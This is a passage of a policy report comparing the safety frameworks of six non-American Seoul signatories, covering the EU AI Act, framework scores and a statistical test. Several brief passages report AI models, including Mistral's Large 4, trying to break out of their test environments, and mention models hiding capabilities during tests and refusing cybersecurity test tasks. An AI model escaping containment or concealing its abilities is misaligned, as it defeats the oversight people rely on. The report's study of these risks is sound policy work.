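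The device argument is more persuasive about actual danger. There is no evidence that any Gauss model came close to the leading systems, and the lack of a threshold does little immediate harm if every model is far below any sensible one. The omission would matter more if Samsung trained a much stronger model.

### Revisions and new models up to December 2026

Samsung does not appear to have revised the framework. In late November 2026, its page on AI ethics principles, last updated on 26 June, still directed readers to the AI Safety Framework and did not mention a new version. The framework has no date or version number, so a reader could easily miss a small change.

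Samsung appears to be testing a new Gauss model, but not one that would clearly count as frontier AI. In November 2026 TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) reported that code in a test version of Samsung's phone software referred to "Gauss 4 E2B". Google uses the label E2B for models with about two billion effective parameters, small enough to run on a phone. If Samsung uses the label the same way, this model is close to the kind its framework was written for. The names suggest internal tests rather than a product announcement, and Gizchina's *One UI 9.5 Reveals Samsung's New Gauss AI Model Tests* (2026) cautions against expecting the feature on every Galaxy phone yet.

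Samsung may be moving towards physical AI, meaning systems that perceive and act in the physical world, such as robots. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development*, describes the appointment of Juan Carlos Niebles to head Samsung's North America AI Center as a shift in this direction. A household robot can injure someone even if its general abilities are far below the frontier. Samsung's current tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness would not show whether such a robot was safe to use in a home.

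## Mistral: from a missed voluntary deadline to European law

Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, develops language models and releases the weights of many of them. It published no safety framework for the February 2025 summit, which the French government hosted, and there was no sign of one by November 2026. The European Union's AI Act has since introduced binding duties for the most powerful models, and Mistral has signed the code of practice that sets out one way to meet them. Under the code, a company writes a framework much like the one Mistral promised at Seoul, but sends it to a regulator in Brussels and may not have to publish it. Mistral could therefore be complying with the law without having made a framework public.

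### Ties to the French state

The French state invests in Mistral, works with it and promotes it. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has taken part in several funding rounds, but its stake is far too small to give it control. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* puts the latest round at €3 billion and lists Samsung, another of the six companies, as a new investor.

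The armed forces ministry signed an agreement with Mistral in January 2026. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, manages the agreement, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. France Travail, the public employment service, has also worked with Mistral on tools for its staff.

On 9 February 2025, the evening before the Paris summit opened, President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. The French government was hosting the summit and was also an investor in Mistral and one of its customers, so it was well placed to ask the company for the framework that was due there. If it did ask, neither side made the request public.

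### No framework at Paris or since

METR still listed Mistral among the companies without a framework in December 2025, and so did the April 2026 version of the SaferAI study.

No later document has been found. In August 2026 Mistral announced Shieldstral, a small open-weights model that classifies content by safety. A business could use it to filter what its chatbot receives and produces, but it does not commit Mistral to testing its own models or to holding one back.

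Mistral does not appear to have given a reason for missing the deadline. The closest it came was its reply to a bad grade from the Future of Life Institute.

### A failing grade and Mistral's reply

The institute included Mistral in its AI Safety Index for the first time in July 2026. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* reports that Mistral came ninth and last, behind xAI and three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai). Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all received failing overall grades, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

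Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. According to Axios, they relied mainly on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey the institute sent to each company. As with SaferAI's scores, a company that publishes little will do badly whatever its private practices.

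Mistral did not answer the survey, although the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said his staff had contacted it many times. That cannot fully explain its rank, because Alibaba did not answer either and came sixth. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, so the grade partly reflects their view of what companies ought to do. Whether Mistral has published a framework, however, does not depend on that view.

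Mistral replied that the institute had designed its method for closed models and that the method penalises open ones. It told Axios that with open weights, businesses decide how to fine-tune and deploy a model and can build the safety controls they need. It also argued that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that risk.

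The first part of this reply does not explain the ranking well. Boursorama points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weights models, and all three finished above Mistral. Meta published a framework while it was releasing open-weights Llama models.

The argument about customers is better, but it only holds for customers who want a safe system. A bank that installs a Mistral model has good reason to limit what the model can do, and it knows its own computers better than Mistral does. But a criminal who downloads the same model also decides how to fine-tune and deploy it. Severe risks mostly come from users like the criminal, and the developer is the last party that can address those risks, which it can do only before it releases the weights.

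Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took a similar position in September 2026, after a month in which OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model on safety grounds and Anthropic's chief executive had urged developers to slow down. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Mensch said that companies need systems to contain AI agents and that Mistral gives its business customers tools to monitor theirs. Mistral had no plans to slow development of its advanced models.

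His complaint has some merit, since OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models broke into outside systems during tests. But a framework is meant to prevent such negligence, and Mistral had not shown the public what it would do differently in its own tests.

### What the AI Act and the Code require

The AI Act sets two tiers of rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. The lower tier starts at 10²³ training operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and requires providers to meet transparency duties and comply with EU copyright law. The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also place a model in this tier because of its capabilities or impact, according to the Act's text as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

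Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Arab48 (2026), a news site, notes that open licences do not remove these duties. The Act exempts some open models from documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk.

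These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. To help companies meet them, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that July, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral is on the Commission's list of signatories. When the Commission first published the list, it noted that xAI had signed only the safety chapter but noted no such limit for Mistral, so Mistral almost certainly signed all three. The safety chapter applies only to companies with a systemic-risk model, but signing it does not show that Mistral has one.

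The safety chapter requires a "Safety and Security Framework". According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must define tiers of systemic risk, justify them, and describe the safeguards it would need at each one. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. These requirements resemble undertakings II to IV of the Seoul commitments, though the forecast goes further than anything in them.

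The framework must also describe who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The Code also requires a changelog explaining how and why the company changed its framework. Naver's 2026 rewrite, which dropped a quarterly review without explanation, would not have met that requirement.

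### How France and Mistral sought lighter rules

Both France and Mistral had argued against binding duties of this kind. In November 2023, during negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for the makers of foundation models, through codes of conduct and initially without sanctions. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and that heavy rules would hold back European companies. Mensch made much the same argument in public, calling for the law to regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, also campaigned for lighter rules. After negotiators agreed on the Act that December, Macron warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. In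 July 2025 Mensch joined other European chief executives in asking the Commission to pause key parts of the Act for two years, arguing that the rules were unclear and hurt competitiveness. Mistral's policy paper on European AI asks for "fast-track mechanisms for talent, capital, and compliance" so that innovators in Europe are not left behind. The campaign did not remove the systemic-risk tier from the Act. It also does not establish why Mistral failed to publish a framework, since Mistral signed the Seoul commitments after making most of these arguments. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mistral also agreed to follow the Code within days of the July 2025 letter.

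### What the public would see

A company that expects a model to pass the threshold must notify the Commission. Under the Code, it then has four weeks to finalise its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It gives the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. By release, it also sends a Model Report with the results of its risk assessment and the safeguards it has applied.

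The rules on publication are much weaker. Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may leave out anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models are similarly safe to or safer than a suitable reference model. This exemption resembles G42's rule for presuming that a weaker model is below its thresholds.

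The AI Office must also keep what it receives confidential. The Code places everything that signatories submit under Article 78 of the Act, which protects trade secrets and other sensitive information.

The table compares the two sets of promises.

| | Seoul commitments | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | The Act is binding; the Code is a voluntary way to comply |
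| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Those with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| When the framework is due | By the Paris summit of February 2025 | At least two weeks before the model reaches the market |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU AI Office |
| What the public sees | The framework | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
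| Penalty | None | A fine |

Mistral might have written a thorough framework, sent it to Brussels and decided that the public did not need a summary. It might equally have written nothing because it considers its models to be below the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell which. Either way, it has not kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

The European system has one advantage over the Seoul text because the AI Office, which reads Mistral's framework, neither invests in the company nor uses its products. Under undertaking VII of the Seoul text, Mistral would share confidential information with the French government, which does both. French officials can still press the Commission to be lenient with a French company.

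### Which Mistral models pass the threshold

Mistral does not disclose enough for outsiders to be sure which of its models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scored the company's disclosures about Mistral Medium 3, found no information on the training computation, the amount of data or the hardware.

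The rule of thumb used above for the Falcon models still allows a rough check, since it gives the amount of training data with which a model of a given size would reach the threshold. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Data needed to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
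| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | About 14 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | About 41 trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 49 to 52 billion | 32 to 34 trillion tokens |

Mistral Large 2 could well have passed the threshold, since TII trained a much smaller Falcon model on 14 trillion tokens that same year. But Large 2 came out before the Act's duties took effect, so Mistral has until August 2027 to comply for that model.

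Large 3 has no such grace period. In June 2026 Mistral's legal website listed it as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk, and offered a downloadable documentation file. Mistral probably did not consider it a systemic-risk model, but the label is not conclusive because systemic-risk models are also general-purpose models.

Large 4 is the most likely of the three to be both above the threshold and already subject to the duties. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell processors. Each can perform up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. A large training run might achieve 20 to 30% of that, and at those rates the whole cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about six to nine weeks.

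Flagship models often take at least that long to train, and Mistral was still training Large 4 when it introduced the preview, so Large 4 probably passed the threshold. It may not have if Mistral used only part of the cluster or needed a shorter run than usual. Mistral could settle the question by publishing how much compute it used to train the model.

Passing the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the provider can submit this argument with its notification. Mistral would have some support from the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter. They assumed when writing it that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10²⁵ operations without being among the most advanced.

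### Large 4 and its release

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model scored 38 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. That made it the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China, but at least five Chinese open models scored higher.

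Large 4 did much better on one cybersecurity test, which requires a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then fix it. It scored 82%, the highest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because they declined the tasks. On the two other tests in the same index, Astra beat Large 4 by 63% to 51% and by 37% to 16%. The results show that Large 4 is a capable hacking tool and will do work its strongest rivals refuse, but not that it is more skilful than they are.

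This makes it hard for Mistral to use TII's defence that its models are too weak for the Seoul commitments to apply. The defence would still be reasonable judging by the general index. But Mistral calls itself "a frontier AI company" in its policy paper, and Mensch told CNBC a week before the preview that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that the next model would narrow it considerably.

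During the preview, Mistral monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, especially in cybersecurity, Journal du Net reports. It also gave selected cybersecurity companies and state authorities a separate, less restricted version so they could test the model's capabilities before the public release. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that Mistral had expected and prevented this.

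These tests are the best evidence that Mistral has implemented any part of the Seoul commitments. State bodies had access to a less restricted model for about three weeks before the weights became public, which is the kind of outside evaluation described in undertaking I. Mistral did not name the governments involved or publish their findings. It has also published no threshold, so it is unclear what result would have stopped the release.

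Mistral released the weights on 29 October. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that the released version was an upgrade, and that testing with governments and corporate users had helped to improve its performance. Testers who examined the preview may therefore not have examined the model that people could download. Mistral could have addressed this with a short statement comparing the two versions on dangerous tasks.

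Stock acknowledged that once the model was released it was "impossible to contain access". Mistral regards this as an advantage. It argues that refusals by closed models can block legitimate security research, and that a company that loses access to its AI provider during an attack is less safe. Open access is a real benefit to, for example, a hospital trying to repair its systems.

However, the automatic blocks protected only Mistral's own service, and the Code's requirements to protect a model's weights from theft end once the developer publishes them. Releasing the weights was therefore the decision that most needed an explanation, but Mistral has published no framework for judging it.

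If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, the legal deadline fell earlier. Mistral was already selling access during the preview, at a launch discount, so it probably placed the model on the European market on 6 October. Under the Code, its framework had to be final by 22 September, and its Model Report was normally due by the day of the preview. Mistral had published neither by November, and it is unknown whether it sent them to the AI Office. The model card it published for Large 4 is a document for users, separate from the Model Report.

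### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had duties under these rules but the Commission could not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026).

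Inadequate safeguards can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office depends partly on companies' own criteria for what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that companies do not have to disclose that they chose these criteria. If Mistral gave the AI Office documents showing that Large 4 had passed its cybersecurity tests, for example, officials would still need to know why it had chosen those tests and that pass mark.

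The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In late August it sent more than thirty companies requests for information about the safety and security of their models and about copyright. Such a request can lead to a formal investigation but is not an accusation. The Commission did not identify the recipients or their home countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

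In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which reports her remarks, does not mention Mistral. The requests had more than thirty recipients, so Mistral may well have been one of them, but neither it nor the Commission appears to have confirmed this. The requests went out more than a month before the preview of Large 4, so even a complete reply from Mistral might not have covered its most capable model.

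## Cohere: a published framework with few firm commitments

Cohere, a Toronto company, develops language models for businesses and governments. It published its safety framework on 11 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit opened. The framework is fairly detailed on computer security and on harms such as biased hiring. It sets aside nuclear weapons and autonomous AI as risks too poorly studied to plan around, and it sets no threshold at which Cohere would stop developing a model. SaferAI gave the framework 8%, the lowest score of the twelve published frameworks.

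### Ties to Canada

Cohere's first large tie to the federal government was funding for computing. In December 2024 the government promised the company up to C$240 million (Department of Finance Canada, 2024). It finalised the sum the following March, as part of a C$725 million project that would give Cohere use of a new Canadian data centre (Government of Canada, 2025). Cohere published its framework between those two dates, but the government's March announcement did not mention it.

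The state then became a customer. In August 2025 two ministers signed a memorandum with Cohere on using its models in the public service, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). BetaKit's *Cohere to open third Canadian office in Ottawa* reports that Cohere also has a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, and is working with the defence company Thales to supply AI to the armed forces.

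On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion as part of a funding round. The round valued the company at C$35.7 billion, according to Cohere (2026), so the full sum would buy about 4.5%. A state-owned investment corporation will hold the stake and pay for it in stages. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said that "jobs and revenue targets are key" to those stages, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. In BetaKit's *Q&A* the next month, he said the stake would keep the company Canadian, let the public share in its profits and give the government "a seat at the table". He would not release the commercial terms, so it is unclear whether he meant a seat on the board.

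Cohere's national base is also changing. In April 2026 it agreed to acquire Aleph Alpha, a German language model developer. The Canadian and German governments supported the deal, and the German government plans to be a major customer, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose*). The merger was still in its final stages on 29 October, though Solomon spoke of it in November as if it were complete. The Seoul definition of a home government does not cover a company with two headquarters. Canada will remain at least one of Cohere's home governments, because Cohere has promised the Canadian government that it will keep its Canadian headquarters and incorporation.

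Cohere, a private company with government support, published a framework, while TII, which the state controls outright, did not. Mistral is a closer match to Cohere because it is also a private company with some state money that sells to governments wary of American suppliers, but it did not publish a framework either. Most of Cohere's present ties to Ottawa are newer than its framework, so they cannot be the reason it published one.

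### Likelihood and severity in a business setting

Cohere (2025) divides the risks from a model's abilities into malicious use, such as cybercrime or the sexual exploitation of children, and harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The company also considers attacks on its own systems, including model theft and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. It then judges how likely and how severe each harm would be for the businesses that use its models, and gives four examples.

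| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user asks for code to spread malware | Low | High to very high |

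This is a clear way to set priorities, and few other companies have published anything like it. But Cohere gave both "low" ratings because employers usually control how their staff use company systems. The ratings depend on the customer, so they would stay the same if Cohere released a model ten times better at writing malware.

Cohere also has no rule for combining the two ratings, so it is unclear whether an unlikely but very severe harm would justify holding a model back. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are meant to settle that question in advance.

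### Safeguards for models and customers

The security measures are the most concrete part of the framework. Cohere restricts access to its systems by role, grants some access only for as long as a task requires, and applies stricter limits to unreleased model weights. Samsung's framework and Naver's first one had no such rule for weights. Before a major release, an independent company tries to break into the software package that contains the model.

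To limit harmful outputs, Cohere filters training data, tests models in the languages its customers use and has people try to make the models misbehave. Customers can choose between "Safety Modes". A publisher might pick the contextual mode to let the model discuss a historical massacre, while an employer might pick the strict mode, which blocks violence, explicit content and profanity. Cohere also tries to reduce over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request. It points out that over-refusal can be unfair, for instance if a model more often refuses to summarise CVs that are not in English.

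Cohere watches for abuse where it can see how customers use a model, and cuts off accounts that break its rules. In private installations it has no access to the customer's data or computers, so the customer has to do the monitoring.

### The "bright line" for launching a model

The framework has one firm condition for release, which Cohere calls its "bright line". A model is ready to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions in performance or security. Cohere promises to investigate and fix any regression before deployment, so it would have to delay a model clearly less safe than the last one. The chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist.

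This test would miss most of what the Seoul commitments are about. Suppose Cohere's current model and its successor both refuse 98 of 100 requests for malware, but the successor is a much better programmer, so when a user does get past its refusals, the malware works. Cohere could launch the more dangerous model without breaking its rule, because the refusal rate has not changed and the coding scores have improved.

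The rule could also allow a slow decline, because Cohere does not define "significant". If the refusal rate fell by one percentage point with each of five releases, it would go from 98% to 93% without any single drop looking large.

The bright line applies only to launches. The framework does not set a level of risk at which Cohere would stop training a model, or a level of dangerous ability at which it would not release one. It therefore does not meet undertaking II or IV of the Seoul commitments.

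### The case for leaving out nuclear and autonomy risks

Cohere is unusually open about what its framework leaves out. It describes how other companies set thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, and explains why it does not. In its view, studies of whether such abilities will arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how the harm would occur. It prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

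Cohere makes a similar complaint about research on biological weapons. It says these studies look at access to information but neglect the other steps an attacker would need to take, and that they don't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Both criticisms were reasonable in early 2025. A person with perfect instructions may still fail in the laboratory, and a model that repeats what a novice could find with a search engine adds little danger.

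Cohere's conclusion is harder to defend, because weak studies leave the probability of a disaster uncertain, and its framework in effect treats that probability as zero. Stelling and colleagues quote the Frontier Model Forum's view that frameworks have to meet the challenge of "preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". They note that older industries such as aviation learned safety gradually from accidents. This may not work for AI, because some harms could be irreversible, abilities can improve faster than safeguards, and a model might hide what it can do during tests. A company that waits for solid evidence of a catastrophic risk might not get it until the catastrophe has happened.

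A company can also set a threshold without a good estimate of probability. Cohere could promise to withhold any model that would help a novice make a pathogen, even if it doubts that it will ever build such a model.

Cohere says that "more work is needed" but does not commit to doing any. It could have promised to run the comparison it finds missing from the research, by giving one group of novices its model and another group only the internet. Cohere could reply that testing for remote dangers takes staff away from work on harms that already occur, such as discrimination in hiring, and this is a real drawback for a company much smaller than OpenAI or Google. But G42's comparison with weaker, already tested models would be a first step that takes little staff time.

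The argument about autonomy is also less convincing after the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral went, or tried to go, beyond their tests. These incidents are the kind of observed evidence Cohere asked for, although they do not show that a model can copy itself and survive on its own. The framework covers part of the problem by listing "excessive agency", a security term for giving an AI system more freedom to act than is safe, among the risks of deployment. The problem matters more now that Cohere sells North, a platform for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

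### The lowest of the twelve scores

Cohere scored 7% for risk identification, 5% for risk analysis and evaluation, 12% for risk treatment and 7% for governance. It ranked last in risk analysis and governance, and tied for last with Naver and Microsoft in risk identification.

Cohere was the only one of the twelve companies to score 0% for a "policy to put development on hold" when a company cannot make a model safe enough. This was one of the criteria that lowered its overall score most. It was also the only company to score 0% for its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Those criteria cover how hard testers try to bring out a model's full abilities, how often they test, whether they allow for improvements after training, and whether outsiders check the protocols and repeat the tests. Under the study's weights, full marks on both would have roughly doubled Cohere's overall score to 16%,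 still below the median of 18%.

Cohere scored zero for evaluations, although its framework mentions testing models throughout development, as well as red-teaming that may include outside bodies such as the American standards agency NIST. A more generous scorer might have given it some credit for these. But the benchmark the framework names, BOLD, measures bias in text and would not show whether a model could plan a cyberattack.

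Cohere did lead on one criterion, scoring 75% for giving priority to severe and probable risks because it has a process for rating likelihood and severity. That criterion counts for only 0.6 of a percentage point in the overall score. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% for justifying its exclusions, which seems low given that Cohere gave a reason, though five other companies scored 0%.

Cohere's document is only slightly closer than Samsung's to a framework for severe risks. It partly addresses one such risk, malware, whose possible severity it rates as high to very high.

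### The argument from business use

Cohere's best defence is that a model's danger depends on who uses it and where. A bank employee using Cohere's model has a known name, a login and an employer who may keep records, unlike an anonymous user of a public chatbot. Cohere acknowledges that the same model would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot. The Seoul commitments partly support this reasoning, since they let companies base thresholds on the context of use.

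The defence depends on Cohere's models staying in that setting. By June 2026 Cohere was advertising Command A+, its "most powerful language model yet", as "available open-source". If anyone can download the model, a criminal can run it without an employer's controls, and the reason for rating malware as unlikely no longer applies. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could also run it without those controls.

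In a private installation, a bank or ministry may well monitor its staff carefully, but Cohere cannot see whether it does. The examples in the framework are mostly office tasks, but Cohere now also works for an intelligence agency and the armed forces, where an error or misuse could do much more damage.

Cohere could turn its defence into a commitment by setting different thresholds for different deployments, which its framework does not do. For example, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws might be acceptable for vetted security teams but not for open release.

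### Revisions and evidence of implementation

Cohere labelled the framework version 1.0 and promised to update it. Stelling and colleagues rescored companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and the April 2026 version of their paper still quotes Cohere's original passage on immature evidence, which suggests Cohere had not revised it by then. Changes in senior staff may require an update. By October 2026 Cohere had a chief AI officer, Joëlle Pineau, and planned to make Aleph Alpha's co-founder Samuel Weinbach its chief research officer after the merger. If either has taken over the chief scientist's duties, the framework should name the person who now decides on releases.

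Cohere itself provides some evidence of implementation. It says its testers looked for cases where a model stopped following safety instructions when the instructions were reworded, and that it turned the results into a test for later models. This is a good example of a finding that led to a lasting check, but it concerns reliability, not severe risks.

The papers and model cards that accompany new models are the natural place to check whether Cohere has kept to its bright line. They would need to include safety scores for the new model and its predecessor on the same tests, and the size of decline that Cohere considers significant. Even complete results would show only whether Cohere had followed its own rule, which does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

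Government institutes could test for those risks. In 2025 Cohere agreed to work on AI risks with the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, according to The Logic's *Cohere wants to sell AI tools to the Canadian and British governments*. In return for the federal stake, Cohere also promised to keep working with the Canadian institute, Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports. Its other published promises cover jobs, computing and research partnerships, but not a stronger safety framework. Under the national AI strategy of June 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada plans to expand the institute to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". If the institute evaluates Cohere's models, it will be assessing a company in which the Canadian government is an investor.

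## The six firms compared with the other signatories

Of the six companies, only G42 has published both thresholds for severe risks and rules for stopping when a model reaches one. The table shows all six companies' records as of late 2026.

| Company | Main tie to the state | Framework published | Severe-risk thresholds | Stopping rule | SaferAI score | Evidence of implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
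| G42 | Ownership and control | 6 February 2025 | Biology and cyberattacks | Pause development or restrict deployment | 24% | Governance board and public test platform; no audit published by May 2026 |
| TII | Ownership and control | None | None | None | Not scored | None for severe risks |
| Naver | Official selection, until January 2026 | 17 June 2024; rewritten 7 July 2026 | None; the 2024 text named two severe risks | Withhold deployment (2024); none (2026) | 10%, for the 2024 text | Safety review of one search product |
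| Samsung | Minority stake held by a public pension fund | Device policy only, February 2025 | None | None | Not scored | None for severe risks |
| Mistral | Public investment | None | None | None | Not scored | State bodies tested Large 4 before its weights became public |
| Cohere | Public money and computing power | 11 February 2025 | None | Fix "significant regressions" before launch | 8% | Repeated test of whether models follow reworded safety instructions |

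The firms that have published frameworks are not always the ones with the best evidence of implementation. Mistral has no framework, but its tests with state bodies are better evidence of work on a severe risk than anything Naver or Cohere has made public.

### The count of all twenty

By December 2025, three of the six firms had published a safety framework, compared with nine of the eleven American signatories and none of the three Chinese ones. The table uses the classification in METR's index.

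| Home country | Signatories | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | 3 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral, Samsung, TII |

The April 2026 version of the study by Stelling and colleagues lists the same twelve publishers. Neither Mistral nor TII is known to have published a framework since, and Samsung still has only its device policy. Naver's rewrite is the only later change that might affect the count. Naver counts as a publisher because of its 2024 text, but it is doubtful whether its current document would qualify.

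IBM and Inflection show that an American headquarters does not guarantee publication. IBM is the closest American parallel to Samsung, since both are large, long-established technology companies that answered the Seoul commitments with a document about their existing concerns. Inflection looks more like TII because its models were unlikely to be near the frontier when the framework was due. Inflection signed even though Microsoft had hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit.

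The Chinese record is the weakest of the three groups, although the Future of Life Institute credits Zhipu with a framework that METR does not recognise. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia all signed only three days before the deadline, but Nvidia published its framework later in 2025. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed and never signed, did more than any of the three Chinese signatories. It worked with the consultancy Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing frontier risks, and also published results from its own risk evaluations.

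### Whether the gap could be chance

Three of six is 50% and nine of eleven is 82%, but with so few companies, one or two decisions can change a percentage substantially. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, measures how likely a gap at least this large would be if publication were unrelated to a company's group.

Of the seventeen companies, eleven American and six from outside the United States and China, twelve have published and five have not. If the five were picked at random, at least three would be among the six, as in the real result, in 1,271 of the 6,188 possible selections, or about 21%. The usual two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely as the real one. Those are the 462 selections in which all six companies have published, which bring the total to 1,733, or 28%.

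This figure, the p-value, is 0.28. Researchers commonly require a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance, and 0.28 is well above that. The result does not show that the two groups behave alike, because with six companies the test can detect only extreme differences. Even if only two of the six had published, the difference would not have met the threshold. The calculation is also a rough guide at best, because the companies watch one another and some share advisers, so their decisions were not independent.

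The result depends heavily on what counts as a safety framework, as the next table shows.

| What counts | The six | American companies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 3 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 0.28 |
| METR's list plus Samsung and IBM | 4 of 6 | 10 of 11 | 0.51 |
| METR's list plus Samsung only | 4 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 0.58 |
| METR's list plus IBM only | 3 of 6 | 10 of 11 | 0.10 |
| METR's list without Naver, because of its rewrite | 2 of 6 | 9 of 11 | 0.11 |
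| Frameworks with capability thresholds | 1 of 6 | 8 of 11 | 0.05 |

If Samsung's device policy and IBM's governance summary both count, the gap looks even more like chance. Counting only one would be hard to justify, but it would give a p-value of either 0.58 or 0.10, depending on which one is counted. A reader could therefore find a difference, or find none, by reclassifying a single company.

The gap is wider on thresholds than on publication. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and G42's is the only one of the nine from outside the United States. The p-value is just under 0.05, but this is weak evidence, because anyone who tries six ways of counting has a fair chance of finding one that falls below 0.05. The result also depends on xAI, which Stelling and colleagues note removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft from the final version. Without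 xAI, the American count drops to seven and the p-value rises to 0.13.

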